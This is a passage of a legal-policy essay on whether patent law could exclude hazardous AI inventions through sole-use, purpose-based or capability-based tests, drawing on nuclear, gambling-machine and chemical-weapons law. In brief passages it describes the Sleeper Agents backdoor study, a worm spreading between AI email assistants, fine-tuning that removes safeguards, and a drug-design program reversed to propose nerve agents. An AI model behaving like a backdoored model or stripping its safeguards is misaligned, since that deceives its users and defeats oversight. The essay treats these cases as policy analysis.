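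A patent claim can describe some technical parts of deployment, such as a classifier that reads each request and blocks those about nerve agents. That claim would cover a safeguard, whereas the dangerous arrangement is often the absence of one. Claim D does include such an absence, in the words "without human approval between steps". The applicant could broaden the claim by deleting those words, so that it covered the system both with and without supervision. A US court would probably regard a claim to Anthropic's vetting of customers as an abstract business idea, and a patent on the model would not need to mention the vetting.

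### Outputs

Sometimes the sensitive thing is a single finding. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had together found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Digital signatures let a message's recipient check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find the attack.

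Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without exposing anyone's messages. Later, on 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. This time they named no algorithms and withheld their methods, although they saw no immediate threat to the public.

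A patent on the technique behind Mythos Preview would contain no information about HAWK. The attack is a separate invention, and somebody could try to claim it as a method of recovering a key or forging a signature. An examiner could assess that application much more easily than claim A, because the application would have to identify the scheme and explain how to break it. But the attack is cryptanalysis, so an exclusion written for AI techniques would not cover it unless the legislature also included what AI systems discover.

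Refusing such a patent would probably achieve little, since anyone who wanted to keep an attack secret would not apply for one. US law also requires a human inventor, as the same appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). An attack that a model generated without a sufficient human contribution might therefore already be unpatentable.

Outputs can also become training data through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. K3 was much weaker than leading US models at writing exploits, which The Decoder considers consistent with the accusation. A plausible explanation is that Fable's safeguards withhold most exploits, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples. If so, Anthropic's deployment choices affected another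 company's training data and, as a result, the weights of its model.

### Techniques that raise capability

A government might still want to exclude techniques, because a few of them improve almost every model that uses them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is good evidence for this, since its hacking score rose steeply even though Moonshot AI had removed the cyber material. The company says it used much more computation for reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects and reworked its training system so that additional computation gave steady gains. The scores do not separate the effect of the better system from that of the extra computation. Even so, general training contributed far more to the model's hacking ability than the removed material did.

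A technique is also hard to contain once it is published. A company can guard its model's weights and supervise its customers, but any competitor with enough data and computing power can use a published method. A patent owner's power to choose licensees offers little protection against a foreign government or a secret project.

The transformer, the design behind most advanced language models, is a historical test case for a categorical exclusion. Google obtained a US patent on it in 2019. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the design, mainly tested it on translation from English into German and French. An examiner reading the application at the time would have had little reason to think about cyberattacks or pathogens. Refusing the patent would not have kept the design from anyone, because the paper was already public.

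The AI techniques that most warrant exclusion may also have the strongest case for a patent. Zuchniarz argues that courts should generally accept AI methods and models because they give computers new capabilities. That argument would apply especially well to a method that greatly widened what models could do, but such a method would also most worry a legislature concerned about misuse.

A narrower exclusion could cover techniques for removing safeguards. Their danger depends less on what the inventor trains the model to do, and an honest patent claim would have to describe the removal. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, so removing that safeguard doesn't require a specialised invention. Researchers also need effective attacks to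 test safeguards, so even this small group of techniques is dual use.

Claim D is harder still, because the agents it covers produce more techniques. Agents running on a university's eight processors might spend a week making a spam filter slightly better, while the same agents on a leading AI company's cluster might find a training method that improves every later model. The claim covers both projects, and the examiner cannot know at filing what the agents will discover.

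## The "useful solely" test

An exclusion could cover any AI invention whose only use is to cause harm, without describing hazardous techniques. The atomic weapons bar works this way, since it applies only to inventions "useful solely" in such weapons. But the bar did not stop a patent on a device containing both uranium and fusion fuel, and most AI methods have far more obvious harmless uses than that device had.

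### The fusion pellet

Keith Brueckner was an American physicist who worked on laser fusion, in which a laser heats a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, the historian Wellerstein (2008) asked about the founding of KMS Fusion, a private laser fusion company, and about security clearances and dealings with the Atomic Energy Commission. Those dealings were probably unavoidable, since weapons scientists also study such pellets because a burning pellet reproduces, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions inside a hydrogen bomb.

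Brueckner tried to patent a pellet with a core of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, about a millimetre in radius. A layer of uranium surrounded the core, and a layer of aluminium or beryllium surrounded the uranium. He also claimed the method of using the pellet. Neutrons from the fusing fuel would split uranium atoms, and the energy released would heat the fuel and keep it under pressure for longer, so more of it would burn.

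The examiner rejected the claims under the atomic weapons bar, and the patent office's board of appeals agreed. The board reasoned that the invention was useful solely in a fuel pellet for laser fusion, and that such a pellet was itself an atomic weapon. For the second point, it relied on the statute's definition of an atomic weapon, whose "principal purpose" test also covers devices for developing weapons. The examiner had shown that the main use of such pellets was weapons development, and Brueckner had not refuted this. When Brueckner asked the board to reconsider, it admitted that the arguments might be compelling on a layman's understanding of "atomic weapon" but held that it was bound by the statutory definition.

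The board's first point is true of almost any invention. A new carburettor, for example, is useful solely in engines that have it. On that reasoning, the word "solely" does not narrow the test, and the main purpose of the finished device decides the case.

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for making US nuclear weapons, filed a brief against the patent office, arguing that the board had in effect replaced "useful solely" in section 151(a) with "principal purpose". That would leave section 151(b), the rule for dual-use inventions, without effect. The University of Rochester, which has a large laser-fusion laboratory, went further. It argued that any use outside weapons ended the patent office's power to reject the application, and that the Department of Energy was the proper judge of weapons applications in any case. The patent office's lawyer replied that Brueckner had produced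 no evidence that this particular pellet would serve peaceful energy production.

Judge Miller reversed the board. Even if the pellet met the definition of an atomic weapon, the patent office still had to ask whether it was useful solely in such a weapon. The record showed a use outside weapons, and the office did not dispute this. No power station ran on laser fusion in 1980, so a use years away was enough. Miller did not weigh that use against the military one. The decision still matters because the Federal Circuit, which took over patent appeals in 1982, treats its predecessor's decisions as binding.

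The examiner had suggested, as a compromise, that the bar not apply if Brueckner limited the claims to a "peaceful purpose". Miller thought this unnecessary. Section 151(b) already excludes weapons use from every patent, so the examiner's rule would only have made every applicant in the field add the same boilerplate.

If an AI statute copied the "useful solely" rule, adding an equivalent of section 151(b) would probably achieve little more. The nuclear provision has a practical effect because it keeps patent owners from asserting rights over a large, lawful weapons programme. Patent owners hardly ever sue criminal gangs for infringement, so an AI provision that removed their right to do so would change almost nothing.

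Brueckner's claims were about as strong a case for exclusion as is likely to arise outside a weapons laboratory. They named uranium and depended on both fission and fusion, and the examiner had evidence of military use. The uranium did not affect the result because the test depends on what an invention is useful for, and a metal can have several uses.

### Gambling machines

Courts had already faced the same question under the general rule that a patentable invention must be useful. In 1817 Justice Joseph Story wrote that inventions harmful to society's well-being or morals did not qualify. His examples were inventions to poison people or to aid private assassination. Later judges applied the principle mostly to gambling machines.

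Some courts looked only at how people had used a device so far. In *Schultze v. Holtz* (1897), a federal court in California held two patents on coin-operated apparatus invalid. The defendants had sworn that the invention was used only for gambling in saloons and could not be used for anything else, and the patent owner offered no contrary testimony.

In *Fuller v. Berger* (1903), Judge Baker upheld a patent on a bogus-coin detector, ruling that a challenger must show that an invention is "incapable of serving any beneficial end". The detector kept the last few coins in view so that a machine's owner could catch anyone paying with fakes. In practice it had been used only to guard gambling machines, but a maker of coin-operated banjo-playing machines had originally asked for it, and that deal failed only because the inventor wanted too much money. Baker doubted that earlier courts had distinguished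 actual use from possible use.

Baker reached this test by adapting a passage from a patent treatise, which considers three rules for inventions such as Colt's revolver. A rule against anything that sometimes does harm would bar patents on steam engines and dynamos. A rule that weighed good uses against bad ones would make each patent depend on a question of fact that nobody could answer reliably. That left the rule that one good use is enough for a patent, even if people use the invention more often for bad ends. Baker added that a revolver patent should remain valid even if every use of the gun up to the trial had been vicious, as long as the court could see a good use for it.

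Judge Grosscup dissented over the injunction, not the patent's validity. He would have refused the injunction because the company suing made gambling machines and had no other plans for the device. The result would have resembled section 151(b), because the patent would have stayed in force but the court would have considered actual use before helping its owner.

*Fuller* also raised the question of what counts as harm. Baker noted that Illinois reportedly prohibited the use of coin-operated gambling machines but not their manufacture or sale, and that some other states allowed them. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this difficulty by naming a specific object, the atomic weapon, whether or not its owner may lawfully have it. An AI statute would have to settle, for example, whether breaking into a foreign government's network is a harm even when an intelligence agency does it as part of its work,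 rather than a criminal gang.

A sole-use test can occasionally defeat a patent. Baker (1922), in *Brewer v. Lichtenstein*, ruled against the owner of a patent on the punch board, a board full of holes with a paper slip hidden in each. A customer might pay five cents to push out a slip, which was good for five cents' worth of sweets or cigars and occasionally a prize as well. The owner argued that a shopkeeper could also count the empty holes to work out the day's sales tax. Baker replied that the claims required coverings that concealed the slips, and concealment served no purpose in bookkeeping. The owner also pointed out that some drawings of lots are lawful, such as those that settle a tied election, but Baker thought these too remote from the practical uses that concern patent law.

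The owner probably could not have solved the problem by removing the concealment. An 1893 patent already described a box of compartments with breakable covers, which could be transparent, and Baker thought the punch board was not inventive even with opaque covers. The concealment made the board a lottery, but it was also the main difference from the earlier box. When an invention has other new features, as most AI methods do, the applicant can drop the harmful one and keep the patent.

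Over the following decades the courts and the patent office accepted weaker evidence of a legitimate use. In *Meyer v. Buckley Mfg. Co* (1936), a federal judge in Illinois held that a coin-operated machine would have been patentable as a toy but that the patent did not describe it as one. An applicant could have met that objection by adding a paragraph to the application. In *Chicago Patent Corporation v. Genco, Inc* (1941), the Seventh Circuit let a game patent stand because a successful player won only further play and the challenger had not shown that the machine was incapable of legitimate use.

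The patent office's own board stopped looking for another use in 1977. In *Ex parte Murphy*, which *Immoral or Deceptive Inventions* quotes, it held that a slot machine was patentable and found no basis for treating inventions "useful only for gambling" as lacking utility. Judge Bryson (1999), in *Juicy Whip, Inc. v. Orange Bang, Inc*, confirmed that the old gambling rule was "no longer the law". That case concerned a drinks dispenser that mixed each drink separately but had a display bowl that customers would take for the source. Bryson held that an invention is useful if it can provide some identifiable benefit, and that protecting consumers from deception is the job of other agencies. He added that Congress remains free to exclude particular types of invention, and cited the atomic weapons bar as an example. The courts no longer use the utility requirement to keep out harmful inventions,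 so an exclusion for hazardous AI would have to come from Congress.

### How much of the product to examine

Congress could require more than a bare possibility of harmless use. Patent law already has a stricter test of this kind in section 271(c) of title 35, which deals with people who help others infringe. A company is liable if it knowingly sells a component specially made for infringing a patent, unless the component is a staple product "suitable for substantial noninfringing use". The result often depends on what judges treat as the component.

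The Federal Circuit's *Ricoh Company, Ltd. v. Quanta Computer Inc* (2008) concerned drives that could both read and write discs, and Ricoh had patents on methods of writing. The trial court found no liability because a customer could use a drive just to read discs, which would not infringe. The appeal judges had to assume Ricoh's claim that the drives contained separate parts used only for the patented methods. On that assumption, they held that liability depended on those parts rather than on the whole drive. Otherwise a seller could escape liability by putting an infringing chip into a larger product. Ricoh gave the example of a patented way of taking messages on an answering machine. Under the trial court's approach, a manufacturer would be liable for selling the machine alone but not for selling it with a built-in telephone. One judge dissented and would have considered the drive as sold.

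The judges distinguished the video recorder, which the Supreme Court had considered in a 1984 copyright case. Viewers could use a recorder unlawfully to build a library of films or lawfully to watch a programme later. The same tuner and recording mechanism did both, so the recorder had no separate part that was useful only for infringement.

Judge Moore (2010), in *Fujitsu Limited v. Netgear Inc*, applied the narrower view to software. Netgear sold wireless equipment with an optional feature that split messages into fragments. The feature was off by default, and more than 40 percent of its settings produced no fragments. Moore held that the feature was "separate and distinct" from the rest of the product and that a customer's ability to leave it off was not another use for it. On this reasoning, an AI product with a dangerous mode could fail the test even if most customers never turned the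 mode on.

The word "substantial" would also make a sole-use test stricter. In *Vita-Mix v. Basic Holding* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that a use is not substantial if it is, among other things, far-fetched, occasional or "experimental". If Congress borrowed that standard for AI, some safety research might not count as a substantial use, because much of it consists of experiments.

Courts can apply section 271(c) because they can compare each use of a product with the patent's claims. *When is the use of a product a "substantial noninfringing use"* (Holman, 2023) discusses *Lundbeck v. Lupin*, which held that the phrase means uses that do not infringe the patent in question, even if they infringe other patents. An examiner deciding whether a use is harmful would have no equivalent text to compare it with, unless the statute supplied one.

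### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The best-known candidate for an AI method useful solely for harm comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina. Swiss officials invited the company to a 2021 arms-control conference to discuss how others might misuse its work. Its program for proposing new molecules normally rewarded predicted activity against a disease target and penalised predicted toxicity. For the talk, staff changed it to reward both. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which reproduces a 2022 paper by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, reports that in under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The program predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

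These were only predictions, since nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, who pointed out that past weapons programmes had often failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. A 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the experiment still showed how easily somebody could redirect a drug-design program, whether or not the molecules were as poisonous as predicted.

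The reversed program still had a legitimate use, since its one known run was a demonstration for arms-control experts. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference, treats the result as a warning. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the researchers wanted universities to teach computing students about misuse and companies to control access to their models. According to Ekins, the team later briefed the White House and spoke at a workshop of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the test in *Brueckner*, the program's use as a demonstration would probably be enough to save a patent on it.

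A definition based on the molecular target would not separate the harmful version from the beneficial one either. Scientific American reports that the company had already used the same software to look for molecules that act on the same target as VX, because such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease.

Ekins reports that publication took five months and that the editor and reviewers removed details even after the researchers had censored the paper themselves. A patent applicant could not leave such details out of the specification.

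Later work describes further protective uses for toxicity prediction. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) points out that chemists need accurate predictors so that programs designing useful molecules do not produce poisonous ones by accident. It argues that removing the most toxic substances from the training data is a poor safeguard, because a model can extrapolate from the milder ones. It proposes adding random errors to the data on dangerous substances before sharing it. In tests on artificial data and on measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, used as a stand-in for toxicity, models trained on the altered data made worse predictions in the range marked as sensitive, as intended.

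The OPCW's scientific advisers published a report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, describes the report's main message as optimistic, with AI helping inspectors review countries' declarations and corroborate reports of attacks. A program that proposes plausible new nerve agents might help by giving laboratories a list of substances to learn to detect.

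### Other candidates

Corrupting training data has both harmful and protective uses. An attacker can slip false records into a dataset so that models trained on it make mistakes, while Campbell and colleagues deliberately put errors into data as a safeguard. A patent claim to "altering selected records so that a model trained on them predicts less accurately" would cover both.

Another candidate is training a model to deceive its users. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They were testing whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour, and it often did not. They could hardly have run that test without first building a deceptive model.

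Programs that spread themselves from one AI system to another have a research use, as do techniques for removing safeguards. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built one that passed between AI email assistants through the text of messages, and used it to develop a detector.

The most plausible case of sole harmful use may be a model adapted to produce sexual images of children. Safety testing gives nobody a reason to build one, because testers need to know whether ordinary image generators can produce such material. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations check this. A specialised model's output could possibly be used to train a detector, but few people would defend that use. Even in this case, an exclusion would apply to little, because the adaptation usually relies on standard methods for teaching an image generator a new subject, and a patent on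 such a method would not mention the subject.

A legislature could make the test stricter by refusing to count research and defence as other uses. The atomic weapons definition partly does this, because a device mainly for developing or testing a weapon counts as a weapon. This works acceptably for atomic weapons because governments do most of the research and do not need patents to encourage it. In AI, many of the people who study attacks work for private companies that sell defences, and the stricter rule would deny them patents too.

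### The four claims under the test

All four sample claims have an ordinary use and would pass easily. An examiner following *Ricoh* might instead look at the most suspicious part of each claim.

| Claim | Ordinary use of the whole | Most suspicious part | Ordinary use of that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: selecting training examples | Cheaper training of any network | None | Not needed |
| B: generating molecules | Finding safer drugs | Option to reward toxicity | Cancer drugs and pesticides |
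| C: finding software flaws | Testing a product before release | Report of inputs that succeed | Reproducing and repairing the flaw |
| D: agents doing AI research | Routine model improvement | No human approval between steps | Running experiments overnight |

Claim B comes closest to failing. *Fujitsu* suggests that an examiner could consider the toxicity option separately even if few operators select it. But the same generator and scoring system work in both directions, so the option is more like the video recorder than Ricoh's separate chip. The option also has legitimate uses of its own. Some cancer treatments attach a highly toxic compound to an antibody that carries it to the tumour, and a chemist designing such a compound wants high toxicity. The claim does not specify what the molecules should be toxic to, so it also covers a search for insecticides.

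If the applicant claimed only the reversed version and limited it to nerve agents that kill people, a strict sole-use test that ignored defensive research might exclude the claim. But an applicant with a new kind of generator would have no reason to claim so little, because a claim to the generator in general would also cover the reversed version. The narrow claim would make sense only if the generator was already known and the reversal was the only new part, much as concealment was in the punch board. An examiner could then probably reject the claim as obvious, since it changes one sign in a known program, and would not need the exclusion.

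## Definitions by purpose

A purpose-based definition depends on what somebody intended or designed a thing for, so it can cover a thing that has many harmless uses. This makes it harder to escape than a sole-use test, which does not cover anything with even one harmless use. The most developed example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that almost every country has joined. Its drafters also faced a dual-use problem, since many chemicals that can kill people are used to make inks, plastics and medicines.

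### The general-purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals. This definition covers a large part of the chemical industry's output. All these chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Arms-control specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement.

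The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemicals are "consistent with such purposes". A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin. Half a tonne would be more than the tests require, so the sarin would count as a weapon even if the director said it was for testing masks. Inspectors who doubt a stated intention can therefore check it against the types and quantities of chemicals held.

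The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose criterion covers even chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's lists and which waterworks use in large quantities. In 2014, OPCW investigators concluded that chlorine had been used as a weapon in Syria, which made it a chemical weapon under Article II.

### The three schedules

The criterion forbids a great deal, but inspectors cannot use it to decide which chemical plants to visit. To guide inspections, an annex to the treaty lists particular chemicals in three schedules. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a chemical is not permitted just because it is missing from them.

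Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. The OPCW's text of the treaty sets yearly thresholds for each site.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration required above | Inspection possible above |
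|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | Ricin | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

One Schedule 2 chemical, the incapacitating agent BZ, has thresholds a hundred times lower than those of the others in its row. For unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons, declarations begin at 30 tonnes.

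A company that declares a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical must also state the chemical's purpose. At Schedule 2 plants, inspectors can then compare the declaration with the company's records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. A patent office would also start with a statement of purpose written by an interested party, but it would have no inspectors to check it.

### Thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in water-based inks, dyes and some resins, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. It can also be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. Between 1985 and 1988 the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than 1,100 tonnes of it, and Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian forces and its own Kurdish population.

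Van Anraat told the trial court he had thought the chemicals were for the textile industry. Prosecutors said he had shipped them through several countries under labels such as "flame retardants", the Taipei Times (2005) reported, and a Japanese business associate testified that Van Anraat knew of their potentially lethal use. The Dutch appeal court sentenced him to seventeen years for complicity in war crimes. Its judgment, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), found that Iraq had depended entirely on him for its supply from 1985.

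The case was tried under war crimes law because the treaty did not yet exist when he made the sales, but it shows how much evidence it can take to prove a purpose. The substance itself was consistent with the textile story. The court, sitting about twenty years later, also had evidence of the shipments, the quantities and the attacks, as well as witnesses. A patent examiner would have little more than the applicant's own description of the technique.

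### Adding Novichok to the list

Novichok is a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. None was listed in the treaty's schedules in March 2018, when attackers in England used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The attack still broke the treaty, because the general-purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok to Schedule 1. Russia objected at first, but changed its position after other countries accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The member countries approved the changes on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), more than two years after the attack. If the treaty had relied on a list alone, the agent would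 have been legal until then.

Three of the four new entries each cover a large family of compounds by giving a common structure and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. The fourth names a single compound, which Russia had proposed, as the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains. A slightly altered version of that compound might be unlisted, with no duty to declare it, but it would still be a chemical weapon if its maker meant to poison people with it.

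An AI statute could copy this arrangement by excluding techniques meant for harm and adding a list of techniques for examiners to scrutinise. The list would be useful only if somebody could investigate what a listed technique was for. Chemical inspectors can investigate a chemical's purpose because a plant has stocks and sales records.

### *Bond* and the kitchen cupboard

Congress copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon into a criminal statute in 1998. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, later discovered that her husband was the father of her closest friend's baby. On at least 24 occasions, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend burned her thumb once and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and she received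 a six-year sentence.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out a chemical weapons conviction, although the prosecutors had a good argument from the statute's wording. The chemicals could cause harm, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that, on the same reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. The Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to reach local crimes, and that whether something is a chemical weapon depends on the particular chemicals and the circumstances of their use.

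Justice Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but on constitutional grounds. He thought the text plainly covered her conduct, and complained that the majority had turned an Act that was "merely broad" into one that was "broad and unintelligible". In his view, nobody could now tell in advance whether the Act covered putting stain remover in a neighbourhood water fountain.

An AI exclusion on the same model might cover "any AI method that can help cause death or serious damage, except where intended for peaceful purposes". The first half would cover almost every general method of training a model, including claim A. The exception would then have to exempt nearly all of them, one application at a time. Courts might also be unable to narrow such a statute as the majority narrowed the Act in *Bond*. The majority did so because states normally prosecute assaults, but patents are entirely a federal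 matter.

### Purpose rules for devices

Congress has written more limited purpose rules for two kinds of device. Under section 2512 of title 18, it is a crime to make or sell a device with reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. An innocent use does not exempt the device from this rule, although it would under the sole-use test.

A device's disguise is often the evidence of its purpose. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* lists the examples that Congress had in mind, including microphones hidden in a wristwatch, a stapler and a martini olive. Congress did not mean to cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although they too can pick up a distant conversation. It is also illegal to advertise any device for use in secret interception, even if the device is mainly useful for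 something else.

In *United States v. Herring* (1993), a federal appeals court applied section 2512 to satellite television descramblers that the defendant had modified so that customers could watch channels without paying. The unmodified descramblers had a lawful use, but the full court upheld the conviction because the modified version was primarily useful for interception.

The second rule, section 1201(a)(2) of title 17, also on govinfo, bans trade in tools for getting round the technical locks on copyrighted works. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests:

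- somebody designed or produced it primarily to get round such a lock;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that;
- the seller, or somebody working with the seller, knowingly markets it for that.

The best-known case concerned DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption from DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the operators of a hacker magazine's website argued that the programmers who wrote DeCSS had wanted to play films on Linux computers, which then had no licensed DVD player. Judge Kaplan held that the programmers' motive did not matter, because removing the encryption was all the program did and was therefore what it was designed to do.

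Both courts looked at what the device did directly and ignored what its maker hoped to achieve. That makes purpose much easier to prove, since a judge can infer it from the design. This test works because Congress had already chosen a narrow function, interception or lock-breaking, to treat as suspect. "Causing harm" is not a narrow function of that kind, so a legislature would have to list the functions it feared, and the definition would depend mostly on that list.

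A technique's apparent purpose also depends on the level at which it is described. DeCSS decrypts DVDs, which lets people watch films they have bought. Claim C finds inputs that break a program's security, which helps the program's author repair it. Claim C is an attack tool if judged by its direct function, but a testing tool if judged by the usual reason for running it.

### Evidence of purpose in a patent application

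A patent application normally includes a title, a description of the problem the inventor set out to solve, and worked examples, all of which can indicate purpose. A claim's opening phrase may also name a use. The applicant's lawyer writes all of this, and US law requires only one credible use, so the lawyer can choose the most respectable one and leave out the rest.

Some facts about an invention's purpose are harder for an applicant to shape. An inventor who used a federal grant must name the agency that paid, so an examiner might learn that the money came from the military. That would prove little about the invention's purpose, since the Pentagon's research agency also paid for early work on the internet. Of the three copyright tests, an examiner could usually apply only the design test, because the other two require a market or an advertisement, and there may be neither when the application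 is filed.

An exclusion based on purpose would at least give applicants a reason to be honest about their purpose. They must tell the patent office any facts they know to be material to whether they should get a patent, and a court can refuse to enforce a patent obtained by deliberate deceit. But the deceit would usually be discovered only if the patent owner sued someone who could afford to investigate, long after the patent office had published the specification.

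A deeper difficulty is deciding whose purpose counts. Under the treaty, it is the purpose of whoever holds a particular stock. A patent claim, however, describes something that thousands of people may use over twenty years, most of them unknown to the inventor. Even if the inventor of claim B cared only about safe medicines, an examiner could not tell from that whether a later user would select the toxic option.

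### A substitute for "types and quantities"

The term "quantities" has no good equivalent in software. Half a tonne of sarin is suspicious because testing gas masks takes only grams, but one copy of a program can serve a single researcher or a million users. The closest equivalent is the amount of computation, but a patent claim to a training method seldom specifies it.

"Types" is more promising. An examiner could compare an application's stated purpose with the features and examples it describes, and ask about anything the purpose does not explain. For example, an application might say it is for finding medicines, while every worked example ranks molecules by how long they linger in open air. A security-testing tool might erase the traces of its visit from the target's logs, which a tester hired by the target would rarely need to do.

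This comparison would catch some careless applicants and perhaps a few brazen ones, but it would require examiners who know what drug discovery or security testing ordinarily involves. Some odd features have good explanations. For example, a security tester may erase logs to find out whether the target's staff notice an intruder who does so. An applicant could add that explanation in a sentence, and the examiner could not check it by inspecting a plant.

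### Granting the patent but limiting the rights

Section 151(b) of the Atomic Energy Act withholds patent rights only "to the extent" that somebody uses an invention in atomic weapons, so nobody has to predict the invention's purpose. A legislature could write the same rule for AI, with cyberattacks or chemical weapons in place of atomic weapons.

This rule would give examiners nothing extra to decide, so it could not lead them to deny a drug company its patent by mistake. But the inventor of a dangerous method would still collect royalties from every lawful user, and the patent office would still publish the instructions. The rule would therefore do very little to stop the patent system from rewarding or publishing dangerous methods.

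A definition by purpose could even protect people who use an invention to do harm. Suppose the owner of claim C sues a company that sells phone-hacking services. Under ordinary patent law, the owner might win damages and an order to stop. Under the new rule, the company could answer that it uses the invention for cyberattacks, and this would be a complete defence, though the company might be reluctant to say so in court.

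Patent owners sometimes use their patents to restrain what others do. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to Monsanto in 2016 on condition that the company not use it for gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. A licensee who breaks such a condition risks an infringement suit. A rule like section 151(b) would remove that threat for the uses that most worry the legislature.

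The rule would have a larger effect if the forbidden use included lawful military work. Patent owners cannot stop the US government from using an invention, but they can claim compensation. A rule like section 151(b) would end those claims for AI weapons, which might save public money. It would make little difference to how dangerous the weapons were, though it might discourage companies from inventing them.

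The words "to the extent" would also be hard to apply to training methods. A switch is either in a warhead or in a hospital scanner, but a company that uses claim A trains one model once, and its customers may then use that model to write millions of harmless programs and a few attacks. A court could not easily say what share of the training run was for the attacks.

### The four claims under a purpose test

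Claim A passes every version of the test except one based only on whether a technique "can help cause harm". Its purpose is to save computation, and that purpose explains all of its features.

An examiner would ask about the option to reward toxicity in Claim B. The applicant could cite cancer drugs or pesticides, and a worked example of either would probably be a sufficient answer. If the examples showed only searches for poisons that act on people, the examiner would have stronger evidence of purpose than any the office could have relied on under the sole-use test.

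Whether claim C is excluded depends on the statute's wording. Excluding inventions "primarily designed to find ways of breaking into software" would cover it, along with much of the security industry's own research. If the exclusion applied only to inventions intended for unlawful intrusion, claim C would remain patentable, because the claimed method runs its tests on an isolated copy. That is some evidence of good intentions, although a careful attacker would also test on a copy.

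A definition based on purpose would not cover claim D, however the definition was worded. The agents exist to improve machine-learning models, and the applicant could honestly say so. One danger people see in such a system is that it might accidentally produce a model its owners cannot control. The general-purpose criterion suits poison gas because people who gas a town intend the harm, but nobody would build the system in claim D in order to lose control of the result.

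## Definitions by capability

A capability-based definition classifies an AI system by what it can do, usually as shown by tests, regardless of what anyone meant it to do. It therefore covers a model that can break into a bank's network, which is dangerous even if its developer built it to fill in spreadsheets. It could also cover the agents in claim D, whose owners might accidentally lose control of the result. US officials and legislators have produced three such definitions since 2023, in two executive orders and a bill. All three apply to AI systems that somebody has built or is building, which makes them hard to apply to a patent claim.

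### The dual-use foundation model

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", including the results of their safety tests. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model met the definition only if it satisfied all of these conditions:

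- its developer had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (having the model predict parts of the data from the rest, such as the next word);
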